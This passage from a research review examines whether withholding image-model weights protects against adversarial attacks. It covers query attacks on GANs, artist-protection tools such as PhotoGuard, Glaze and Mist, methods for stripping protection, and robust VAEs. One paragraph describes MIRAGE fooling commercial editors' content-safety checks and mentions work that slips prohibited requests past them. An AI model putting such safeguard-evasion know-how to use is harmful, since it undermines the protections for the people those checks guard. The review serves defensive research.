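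The number of queries needed also depends heavily on how success is defined. In *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) tested an earlier version of the method on GANimation. It needed an average of 393 queries when the remaining edit had to be unnoticeable, but 83 when they doubled the permitted error.

The number of queries needed also depends on the target model. LaS-GSA needed about 40,000 queries or more on the CycleGANs but fewer than 4,000 on GANimation, where Ruiz and colleagues had removed the attack's limit on how much each pixel could change. A developer can't assume that a hidden model is as hard to attack as the CycleGANs were.

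### Comparison with an attacker who has the weights

StarGAN gives the fairest comparison because the same researchers also attacked it with full access. In *Disrupting Deepfakes*, Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) used the weights to compute the gradient directly. They counted a distortion of 0.05 or more as success, the same threshold as in the query attacks. All 250 attempts succeeded, and a single gradient step was enough. The query attacks also succeeded every time, but needed an average of 136 queries with LTP and 444 with SimBA.

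These success rates don't show how much each attack distorted the output. With the weights and 20 steps, the average distortion was about 1.5, thirty times the threshold of 0.05, while the query attacks stopped as soon as they reached the threshold. An attacker without the weights who wanted to cause as much damage as possible would need more queries, and might still not match the white-box result. For StarGAN, secrecy did not prevent the basic attack, but it meant that each photograph required more than a hundred queries instead of one or a few steps on a private machine.

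The gap appears larger on CycleGAN. Using the weights, the same researchers distorted every test picture for two CycleGANs, one that turned horses into zebras or back and another that imitated Monet. Yeh and colleagues' query attacks succeeded 40% to 95% of the time, but these attacks aimed to restore the original photograph, which is harder, so part of the gap is not due to access.

An attacker who has a model's weights may still not know how the service processes images before editing them. Ruiz and colleagues found that their white-box attack became much less effective when the service blurred each photograph first and the attacker did not know the type or strength of the blur. But when they switched between several kinds of blur while computing the attack, it worked against a variety of them, so hiding the blur gave little lasting protection.

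### What the owner can notice

An attacker who estimates gradients through queries sends the same photograph again and again with tiny changes, which few ordinary customers would do. Ruiz and colleagues think a website could detect and then slow or block an attack that takes tens of thousands of queries per photograph. They add that such attacks can take days for 100 photographs.

Copying a generator is harder to detect. The attacker asks for random samples, just as an honest customer might, so the owner can notice only how many samples the attacker takes. If the owner has already published enough samples, the attacker doesn't need to query the service.

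A query limit can also affect some attacks much more than others. If each customer could make 10,000 queries, an attacker would struggle to make a good copy with Hu and Pang's method, and would rarely succeed against a CycleGAN with LaS-GSA. But the attacker could still use SimBA to attack about 22 photographs on StarGAN, without any warm-up.

Ordinary file formats may offer some accidental protection. Yeh and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.001 when testing a direction. A standard image file stores only 256 levels of brightness for each colour, so its smallest step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A website that accepts only such files would round most of these test changes away. An attacker could use larger changes, but would then measure the gradient less precisely. A VAE that draws its codes at random adds more error, because the output can change even when the input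 does not. The attacker can average the outputs of repeated queries, but this takes more time and leaves a longer record of queries.

The table shows what secrecy gains a developer against each method.

| What the developer hides | How an attacker gets round it | Cost in the experiments | What secrecy still gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and loss functions | Predict them from a generated picture | One picture, plus a collection of known generators to learn from | Some uncertainty, since roughly one answer in five is wrong |
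| Generator weights, to prevent copying | Train a new GAN on samples | About 50,000 samples | Time and expense, or nothing if enough samples are already public |
| Generator weights, to prevent forged codes | Estimate gradients by submitting codes | 513 queries per step for a 512-number code, by simple arithmetic | Time and a chance of detection; this method fails if customers cannot choose codes |
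| Weights of a picture-editing GAN | Search with altered photographs | From 136 queries per photograph after a warm-up to about 80,000 | Time and a chance of detection, but little of either on the easiest targets |
| Encoder weights of a VAE-type model | Craft the picture on a related encoder | No queries to the target | Nothing if a close enough relative is public, and possibly a good deal if none is |

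## What followed from publishing the encoder of Stable Diffusion?

Stability AI and its research partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with all its weights, including those of its VAE-type encoder, so anyone could compute the gradients needed to attack the encoder. Many of the attacks that followed were meant to protect people. Researchers built tools that let artists and photographers slightly alter their pictures before posting them, so that other people could not use Stable Diffusion to edit or imitate them properly. Withholding the encoder would have blocked these protective attacks along with any malicious ones.

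### What the developers published

A latent diffusion model does most of its work on compressed pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture, which contains 786,432 numbers, into a code of 16,384 numbers. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, give the denoiser's loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_{t+1}, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

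where $z_0$ is the picture's code, $z_{t+1}$ is the noisy code, $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the program added at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction of it. To make a new picture, the program removes the noise from a random code and then runs the decoder.

To edit an existing picture, the program uses the encoder to turn it into a code, adds some noise to the code, and then removes the noise while following the user's written prompt. Fine-tuning also needs the encoder. Someone who wants to imitate a person or a painter trains the model further on a few pictures of that person or by that painter, which the encoder first has to turn into codes.

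Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 came with their autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) and use the same latent codes, so an attack on one version's encoder should work on the others. SDXL kept the autoencoder's layout but has newly trained weights. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 replaced it with autoencoders, also published, that store 16 numbers for each small patch of the picture instead of four.

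Withholding only the encoder would probably not have worked for long. Outsiders could have used the denoiser and decoder to generate millions of pictures from text, saved the latent code that produced each one, and trained a new network to recover the code from the picture. That network would have served as an encoder for editing and fine-tuning. To prevent both, the developers would have had to keep the decoder private too and run Stable Diffusion as a service.

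### PhotoGuard

Salman and colleagues' tool, PhotoGuard, comes in two versions. The simpler one adds a small change, $\delta$, to a picture $x$ so that the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ gives it a misleading code:

$$\delta_{encoder} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{targ}\rVert_2^2$$

The target code $z_{targ}$ can be that of a plain grey picture. The method is essentially the latent attack of Kos and colleagues, with a fixed limit on how much any one number in the picture can change. Salman and colleagues set that limit, $\epsilon$, at 16/255, or 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They chose it to allow changes large enough to disturb the model but too small for people to notice.

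The other version, the diffusion attack, is designed to make the finished edit look like the grey picture. Its gradients pass through the encoder, the denoiser and the decoder. The denoiser runs many times for each edit. Computing the gradient through every run needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues computed it through only a few.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by comparing edits of protected pictures with edits of the same pictures without protection. The table gives the results for 60 edits. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 when two pictures are identical.

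| Change added to the picture | FID between the two sets of edits | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Both attacks changed the edits much more than random noise did. Salman and colleagues describe the edits of pictures with random noise as almost identical to the ordinary ones, so an FID of about 83 on this few pictures can mean that the edits hardly changed.

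The encoder attack degrades the image, but the model still follows the prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked for two men at a wedding, the model drew two men in wedding suits, with visible faults. After the diffusion attack, the suits disappeared too.

### Glaze and Mist

Two other tools from 2023, Glaze and Mist, are meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such tools, explains how each one uses the encoder. Glaze first uses an existing model to redraw the artist's picture in an unrelated style. It then alters the original so that the encoder gives it a code closer to that of the redrawn version. A model fine-tuned on the altered picture should learn the wrong style. Glaze limits the visible difference, as measured by LPIPS, rather than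 the change to each pixel.

Mist combines an encoder attack like PhotoGuard's with a method from an earlier tool, AdvDM, which maximizes the denoiser's loss to make it harder for the model to learn from the picture. Mist's developers found that the encoder attack depends heavily on the target picture, and they recommend one with high contrast and sharp edges.

The encoder seems to be the weak point. According to the survey, Xue and colleagues also attacked the denoiser directly, by changing the code the encoder produces instead of the picture, and the attack was ineffective even when they allowed larger changes. This suggests that diffusion models without an encoder, which remove noise directly from the pixels, would be harder to attack.

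Some indirect evidence supports this idea. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) lists PDM-Pure, which relies on a diffusion model that works on pixels, among the ways to strip protective changes out of a picture. PDM-Pure could hardly clean the pictures if the changes misled its model as badly as they mislead Stable Diffusion's encoder. However, the tools computed those changes for Stable Diffusion, so a pixel-based model might still be vulnerable to changes computed for it.

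### When the imitator does nothing about it

Protective tools still work on the models they were designed for if nobody tries to remove the protection. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) compared nine older tools with their own, PDM, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They limited the change to the pictures to 12/255 and fine-tuned the model on four protected pictures of each of 20 people, and on four by each of 20 artists.

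The face score in the table is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by how closely the faces resemble the real person. The style score measures similarity to the artist's real work. Low scores mean strong protection.

| Tool | Seconds per picture | Face score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
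| Mist | 11.3 | 0.152 | 0.263 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| PDM | 1.0 | 0.061 | 0.156 |

PhotoGuard and Mist cut the face score by about two-thirds. AdvDM, which targets the denoiser's loss without a separate attack on the encoder, cut it by less than a quarter. PDM is a small diffusion model that generates protective changes without searching for a new one each time. Park and colleagues trained it using the public weights of Stable Diffusion.

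Protection against editing looks less reliable. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) tested PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers had a language model rewrite the captions of about 8,000 photographs, sometimes slightly and sometimes completely, and used the new captions as prompts. They measured how well each edited picture matched its prompt using two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++.

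With slightly altered captions, PhotoGuard failed to reduce the match for 54% of the photographs on one score and 62% on the other. With completely different captions, it failed for 62% and 68%. When Tang and colleagues asked for a different artistic style, PhotoGuard failed for 78% and 68% of photographs, and Mist and Glaze each failed for 54% and 57% of paintings. Random noise also tended to improve the match. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model treats noisy areas as parts it can redraw.

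The tools may still protect people despite these results. If someone edits a photograph of a girl with the prompt "Two cats lounging on a couch", a good picture of two cats doesn't harm her. PhotoGuard might even have improved the match to the prompt by making the output depend less on her photograph. Salman and colleagues measured how much protection changed the edit, while Tang and colleagues measured whether the edit followed the prompt. A person worried about fake photographs would want to know whether the edit still looked like them, and neither group measured that directly. But Tang and colleagues' results do show that editing a protected picture often doesn't produce the obviously ruined output that users of these tools may expect.

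### When the imitator fights back

The owner of a picture has to choose its protection before posting it and cannot update copies that other people have already saved. An imitator who has saved a copy can wait for better ways to remove the protection.

Kim and colleagues tried seven such methods, from JPEG compression to cleaning the picture with another diffusion model, and counted the result of whichever worked best on each picture. They measured protection by the FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4. These methods reduced PhotoGuard's score from 202 to 92 and Mist's from 234 to 91. Kim and colleagues' own tool, BlurGuard, blurs the protective change so that it resembles the natural detail of the picture. Its score started lower but fell only from 116 to 108.

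An imitator can also alter the model. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) briefly retrained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it could reproduce protected pictures accurately. They then fine-tuned the model as usual on photographs of ten people, five from each of two collections. The table gives their face scores for the CelebA-HQ collection. The score works much like the one Park and colleagues used, but here a high number means the imitator succeeded.

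| Tool | Autoencoder unchanged | Encoder and decoder retrained | Only encoder retrained | Only decoder retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Mist | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Glaze | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| MetaCloak | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Retraining both the encoder and decoder raised the score in all nine of the study's settings, and retraining the encoder alone produced most of this gain. Retraining only the decoder made little difference, which is further evidence that the protection works by distorting the codes. The table has no score for unprotected photographs, so it does not show whether the recovery was complete.

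Both this attack and the protective tools need the autoencoder's weights. Publishing the weights helped both sides, but imitators gained an advantage because they could respond to protections already in place.

Unprotected copies of an artist's older work can also weaken the protection. *WaveGuard*, the tool in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026), was of little use when an imitator had ten of an artist's pictures and eight were unprotected. The style score was then 0.816, compared with 0.844 when all ten were unprotected and 0.664 when five were.

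A developer could help by releasing a model designed to work with protection tools such as Mist. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn any picture protected by Mist into a harsh pattern. They then retrained the encoder, as an attacker might, to remove this behaviour. They measured protection by the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, which was 0.225 for the original model.

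The simplest version scored 0.751 at first, but fell below 0.225 after one pass through the attacker's 73 training pictures. Another version, which Kang and colleagues had trained against long simulated attacks, still scored 0.622 after 20 passes, but only 0.495 in a second run. This version also reproduced ordinary pictures less accurately, with roughly three times the squared error of the simplest one. Kang and colleagues say the result delays an attacker with one consumer graphics card but is "not security".

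The defence also requires that nobody can get the original autoencoder, because an attacker who has it can put it back without any training. The original is already public for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Kang and colleagues used only as a test case. Their approach would suit a new model that its developer has never released in any other form.

### Glaze's unpublished code

Glaze relies on a public encoder, but its developers distribute Glaze itself as a finished program and have not released its source code. The argument for this is the same as for withholding a model. Someone who knows exactly how the program chooses its changes to a picture could design a tool to remove them, and artists who have already posted their pictures could not respond.

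The objection is that outsiders cannot test Glaze properly. In the CAT paper, Peng and colleagues wanted to compare nine settings with the same limit on the change to each pixel. Glaze does not let users set that limit, so they ran it at maximum strength, and its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the others. Artists need such comparisons to decide which tool to trust before they post anything.

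Keeping Glaze's code secret did not protect it from CAT, a method that needs only protected pictures and the public autoencoder. Peng and colleagues had never seen the code, yet retraining the autoencoder raised the imitator's score from 0.36 to 0.61. General cleaning methods such as JPEG compression don't require the code either.

An attacker can also study a closed program by using it. Kang and colleagues point out that anyone with a public protection tool can run it on spare pictures and collect clean and protected versions of each. An attacker would need such pairs to train a program that removes the protection. Keeping the code private may still prevent attacks that exploit a particular flaw in it, but the studies here do not measure that benefit.

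### Do the changes work on a different encoder?

Withholding an encoder would achieve nothing if changes to images computed on one encoder worked on every other. Several studies report that protection carries over between versions of Stable Diffusion. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that changes made on any one of versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 lost little of their effect on the other two. WaveGuard computes its changes with the encoder of version 1.5, and they also hindered style copying by version 2.1. These versions share their latent codes, so the results are only weak evidence that such changes would work on an unfamiliar encoder.

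In a harder test, Kim and colleagues computed the protective changes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, applied all seven cleaning methods, and edited the pictures with two newer models. The table gives the FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures for each model, using the most effective cleaning method.

| Tool | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 92 | 113 | 73 |
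| AdvDM | 98 | 98 | 72 |
| Mist | 91 | 120 | 64 |
| BlurGuard | 108 | 118 | 74 |

On these figures, most of the tools seem to work better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on the model they were designed for, probably because the models differ in how strongly they react to any small change in a picture. A comparison with random noise would help to settle this, but the results for the newer models do not include one. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, random noise alone gave an FID of 83, higher than any of the FLUX.1 scores. That experiment used different pictures and models, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the effect on FLUX.1 may have been small.

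Kim and colleagues also tested SimSwap, a face-swapping GAN unrelated to Stable Diffusion, and conclude that the protection carried over. However, the results from protected and unprotected pictures differed by an LPIPS distance of only 0.02 to 0.03, about as much as the pictures themselves differed before swapping.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *IPV-Bench*, did include random noise in their tests, which covered models that turn a photograph into a video. They applied five tools, including PhotoGuard and Mist, to 500 pictures and made videos with four models. Three of the models have public weights, and the fourth, Seedance, is a commercial service. For each model, they also worked out how much two sets of videos could differ by chance.

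Only 4 of the 20 combinations of tool and model exceeded that level, and none of them involved Seedance. Mist accounted for two of the four, but it also damaged the photographs more than any other tool. On two of the models, random noise disrupted the videos at least as much as any tool did.

Most of the tools also failed on the models with public weights, so secrecy explains only some of these failures at most. A new design can apparently defeat changes made for an old one even if the developer publishes the new design. But keeping the weights secret makes it harder to compute changes that suit the new design.

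### Editors with unpublished weights

In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on current commercial systems. They computed protective changes for 148 pictures on the open-weight editor FLUX.2 Klein, with a limit of 16/255, and submitted the pictures to three commercial editors in June 2026. For the first four tools, the table gives the share of edits that failed, according to an AI model that judged whether each edit had followed its instructions or, for photographs of people, still showed the same person. For their own tool, MIRAGE, it gives the share of requests that the editors refused.

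| Tool | GPT-Image 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| TDAE | 14% | 12% | 7% |
| BlurGuard | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| MIRAGE | 100% | 89% | 94% |

The first four tools barely worked, although TDAE and BlurGuard were designed partly to carry over to other models. Protection may not have caused some of the failed edits, since these editors also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. The same tools did degrade edits by FLUX.2 Klein itself.

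Estimating gradients through queries would also be difficult. Nasery and colleagues calculate that each picture would take thousands of queries, at 15 to 30 seconds per query, and cost more than US$50. An attacker could search some of the older face-editing GANs with a few hundred queries, so commercial editors appear to be much harder targets. This is the best evidence that withholding an encoder works today. But the companies do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the resistance comes from a hidden encoder and how much from other differences, such as a stronger model.

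Commercial image editors check each submitted picture for prohibited content before editing it. MIRAGE attacks this check rather than the hidden generator. It alters a harmless photograph so that the checking system classifies it as sexually explicit and refuses the request. Nasery and colleagues had no access to the companies' checking systems, so they computed the changes on eight public models, most of which match pictures to text, and relied on the hidden systems having learned similar features.

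A company can therefore keep its encoder private and still be attacked through another part that resembles public models. *DiE-VL* (2026) uses a similar approach on editors that rely on a pretrained vision-language model to interpret the picture and the instructions. It aims to protect a picture from several editors at once by disturbing that shared component. These methods could also serve malicious purposes. Someone could use MIRAGE to get another person's harmless pictures refused, and Nasery and colleagues cite research that used public models in the opposite way, to get prohibited requests past the checks.

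JPEG compression and resizing did not weaken MIRAGE's protection in a test on 48 photographs of people. But when Nasery and colleagues used four public recognition models to reverse the change, the editors refused only 6% to 11% of requests. An imitator can also avoid the checks by editing the picture with an open model.

Salman and colleagues proposed another way to protect pictures from closed models. Developers would run a service that adds protective changes to any picture a user submits, and would train future models to respond to the same changes. A company could do this without publishing its encoder. If the changes always steered the model towards a grey picture, the service would also be of little use to an attacker who wanted a specific output. But imitators could submit as many pictures as they wanted and use the clean and protected versions to train a tool that removes the protection.

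## Can models be made to resist attackers who know everything?

Withholding an encoder makes it harder for an attacker to find a change to a picture that does damage. A developer can instead try to ensure that no small change does much damage, so that publishing the weights would be of little help to an attacker. Researchers developed most of these defences on small VAEs between 2019 and 2022, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. A 2025 study applied the approach to the encoder of Stable Diffusion.

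### Why VAEs are fragile

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, argue that VAEs are vulnerable because a small change to the picture can greatly change its latent code, and a small change to the code can greatly change the output.

If an encoder's codes have almost no randomness, the decoder could turn neighbouring codes into very different pictures, and an attacker could switch between those pictures with a tiny change. Randomness discourages this because a photograph's code then varies a little from one draw to the next, so the decoder has to turn all the nearby codes into similar pictures.

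The Lipschitz constant measures how fragile a network can be. For a network $f$, it is the smallest number $M$ for which

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert_2 \le M\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If the encoder's constant is 5 and the decoder's is 4, a change of 0.1 to the picture moves the code by at most 0.5 and the output by at most 2, leaving aside the randomness in the code. The two-pixel encoder described earlier, $z = 2a + 0.1b$, has a constant of about 2. That is why the attacker needed a change of at least 0.20 to raise the code by 0.4.

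The Lipschitz constant bounds how much a change to the input can change the output, even in the worst possible direction, so the same limit applies to an attacker who has every weight and one who guesses. A developer can limit the constant for the whole network by limiting it for each layer. For example, if three layers each at most double the distance between two inputs, together they multiply it by at most eight.

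### Smoothing the latent codes

One way to get smoother codes is to give the KL term more weight in training, which produces a model called a β-VAE. The bell curves overlap more, but the pictures get noticeably worse. Willetts and colleagues put the extra weight on only one part of the KL term, the total correlation:

$$TC = KL\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole training set, and $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of the $j$th number in the code alone. The total correlation is zero when the numbers are independent, and large when, for example, two of them always rise and fall together. In the paper's experiments, penalising the total correlation gave wider bell curves and did less harm to the pictures than a β-VAE did.

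Picture quality still dropped, so Willetts and colleagues added the penalty to a VAE with several layers of codes. This worked when every layer fed the decoder, a design they named the Seatbelt-VAE. It did not help when the decoder used only the bottom layer, perhaps because an attacker then had just one layer to manipulate.

The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that reads the latent codes, before and after an attack, on the house numbers in SVHN and the small pictures in CIFAR-10.

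| Model | SVHN, before | SVHN, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| VAE with total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE did best under attack, but it still lost about a quarter of its accuracy on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it was also less accurate than the ordinary VAE without an attack.

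In their tests on pictures of chairs and faces, the heaviest penalties only doubled their measure of how far the output stayed from the target picture. The remaining mismatch between the attacker's code and the target's code grew about ten million times, but that figure is less impressive than it sounds, because this kind of training can change the scale of the codes, which makes mismatches hard to compare between models.

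### Correcting the code after encoding

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, left the trained model alone and corrected its codes. An altered kitten photograph still looks like a kitten, so if its code decodes to a payment request, the code does not fit the picture. The defender can then use the decoder to look for a code that fits better.

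The correction tries to make the following quantity small, where $x^a$ is the picture that the system received:

$$U(z) = -\log P(x^a|z) - \log P(z)$$

The first term is large when the code decodes to something unlike the picture, and the second is large when the code is far from the centre of the code space. A sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) starts from the encoder's code and takes a series of partly random steps. It uses the gradient of $U$ so that most steps land where $U$ is small.

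Kuzina and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the corrected codes for an attacked picture can differ from the encoder's codes for the original. The limit has one part that shrinks as the sampling runs for longer, one that reflects errors the encoder makes even without an attack, and one that shrinks as the attacker's change gets smaller. The result applies only when that change is extremely small, so it gives no guarantee against a realistic attack.

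In the experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity columns compare the model's output for the original picture with its output for the attacked one, where 1 means identical. The last two columns give the accuracy of a classifier applied to the codes of unattacked pictures.

| Pictures | Similarity, no correction | Similarity, corrected | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, corrected |
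|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.36 | 0.76 | 90% | 76% |
| Clothing | 0.47 | 0.54 | 78% | 56% |
| Coloured digits | 0.19 | 0.90 | 100% | 42% |

The correction made the outputs much more stable for digits, though not for clothing. Kuzina and colleagues write that it does not reduce performance on ordinary pictures. Reconstruction of these pictures did improve, but the classifiers became much less accurate. The correction also takes time because it needs up to 1,000 steps for each picture, and each step computes gradients through the decoder.

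The same experiments cast doubt on whether the total-correlation penalty helps when the VAE has only one layer of codes. With the penalty and no correction, similarity for handwritten digits was 0.46, better than the ordinary VAE's 0.36, but similarity for clothing was 0.42, worse than the ordinary VAE's.

Most of these results assume that the attacker uses the encoder and ignores the correction. Kuzina and colleagues think this is reasonable because the correction uses the decoder, which the attacker may not have. The main results therefore depend partly on secrecy. Kuzina and colleagues also tested an attacker who accounted for the correction, and found that a successful attack was much harder to construct.

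### Proving a limit on the damage

A defence that survives today's attacks may fail against next year's. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, instead proved a limit that holds for every possible attack up to a certain size. The developer chooses the largest acceptable change in the output, $r$, and the probability, $p$, that the output must stay within it. A probability is necessary because a VAE's output varies even when the picture stays the same. If the encoder's bell curves have fixed widths $\sigma$, the model meets this standard for every change to the picture smaller than

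$$R = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-p)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2}$$

where $a$ is the decoder's Lipschitz constant and $b$ is the constant for the part of the encoder that computes the centres of the curves. Barrett and colleagues enforce these constants during training by adjusting each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch a distance by more than a set factor. Their paper has a second formula for $R$, and the developer can use whichever gives the larger value.

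They tested the method on handwritten digits with $r = 8$ and $p = 0.5$. If both of the formula's constants are 5 and $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2$ is 0.1, the margin is about 0.22. Raising both constants to 10 reduces the margin to about 0.05.

This is a weak guarantee. A change of 0.22 spread over 784 pixels is less than 0.01 per pixel, while the output is allowed to change by about 0.29 per pixel. The model only has to stay within that limit half the time. The attacks by Kos and colleagues on the same collection of digits changed the input by about 3 on average, more than ten times the margin.

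The models did better in practice than the proof guaranteed, and resisted attack better than ordinary VAEs. But Barrett and colleagues found that only constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. With lower values, the model reconstructed pictures badly, and with higher ones it was no more robust than an ordinary VAE. They tested small networks with three layers, so it is uncertain whether a large image generator could have a useful guarantee.

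In their 2022 paper *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues compared several of these defences under the same attacks. Their own model is an autoencoder with no randomness in its codes. They strengthened it with adversarial training, attacking the model during training and teaching its encoder to give an attacked picture a code close to the original's.

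The table shows results for an attacker who tried to do as much damage as possible with an L2 change of up to 5. Higher similarity means a more robust model, and lower FID means better generated images.

| Model | Digits, similarity | Digits, FID | Faces, similarity | Faces, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.08 | 43.2 | 0.55 | 69.5 |
| Total-correlation penalty | 0.28 | 45.6 | 0.64 | 75.1 |
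| Limited Lipschitz constants | 0.33 | 59.5 | 0.64 | 77.9 |
| Smooth encoder (an earlier form of adversarial training) | 0.54 | 47.3 | 0.76 | 72.7 |
| Saseendran and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 39.4 | 0.80 | 52.0 |

The first three defences made the pictures worse, and the one with a mathematical guarantee made them worst. Saseendran and colleagues' model had the best pictures and the most robust output. Its picture quality came mainly from its underlying design, since its FID on digits was 38.9 before they added adversarial training. They warn that the model may not resist newly discovered attacks, and recommend testing it continually after release.

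### Retraining the encoder of Stable Diffusion

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SRL-VAE, a version of Stable Diffusion's VAE produced by adversarial training. For each training picture, a program searches for the change of up to 8/255 per pixel that most damages the reconstruction. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the attacked picture decodes to the original.

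A robust encoder is useful only if the rest of Stable Diffusion can work with its codes. Lee and colleagues therefore left the decoder unchanged and added an "originality loss", which penalises the new encoder when its code for an unaltered picture differs from the original encoder's. Training used 100,000 pictures and took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

The researchers tested the encoder on 100 pictures protected with PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze. They edited each picture with and without its protection and compared the results. A low FID and a high CLIP similarity, which compares the content of the edits, both mean that the protection had little effect.

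| Tool | FID, old encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | CLIP similarity, old encoder | CLIP similarity, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146 | 61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86 | 57 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

SRL-VAE removed most of PhotoGuard's effect, even though PhotoGuard changed pixels by up to 16/255, twice the limit used in training. SRL-VAE also resisted Nightshade, a tool that alters training pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them draws, for example, a car when asked for a cake.

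Most measures of image quality improved slightly. On ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, the FID between pictures and their reconstructions improved from 8.8 to 7.9, while LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Part of the gain may have come from the extra training alone, because Lee and colleagues' comparison did not include an encoder given the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures.

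SRL-VAE still involved a trade-off between robustness and quality. Reducing the weight of the originality loss to a tenth made it better at reconstructing pictures altered by PhotoGuard, but Lee and colleagues kept the higher weight to protect the quality of ordinary pictures. Removing the originality loss completely raised the FID on ordinary photographs to 15.5.

These results do not show that SRL-VAE can resist an attacker who knows everything, because Lee and colleagues did not report any attack computed for the new encoder. An artist or attacker with its weights could run PhotoGuard's method on them directly and might find changes that work. Lee and colleagues found that the new encoder's codes react more smoothly to changes in two random directions, but attackers choose the most damaging direction they can find.

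Robustness can also harm artists. An encoder that resists hostile changes will also resist protective ones, so a developer who released SRL-VAE would give imitators a way around the tools artists use to protect their work.

### Models that only look robust

A model can pass a robustness test because the attack was weak. Ramanaik and colleagues, who developed the GRILL attack, argue that this has happened with autoencoders. Each layer of a network stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are the layer's singular values. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A layer whose largest singular value is 10 and whose smallest is 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000, which makes it ill-conditioned.

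The same factors multiply the gradient, so two such layers can shrink part of it to a millionth of its size. In a purely linear network, a tiny gradient would mean that the direction was harmless. Real networks are not linear, and their output can be almost flat around the original picture but change sharply a little further away, so a standard attack may stall on the flat part.

Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL, an attack that also draws on the gradients of other layers, on five autoencoders. They looked for a single change that would damage the output for any picture. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the best standard attack. The last column covers models defended with Kuzina and colleagues' HMC correction, which both attacks took into account.

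| Model | Ill-conditioning | GRILL's advantage, no defence | GRILL's advantage, HMC correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a VAE with many layers of codes | Severe in many layers | 38% to 57% | Up to 102% |
| DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder | Severe in one layer | 14% to 16% | Up to 15% |
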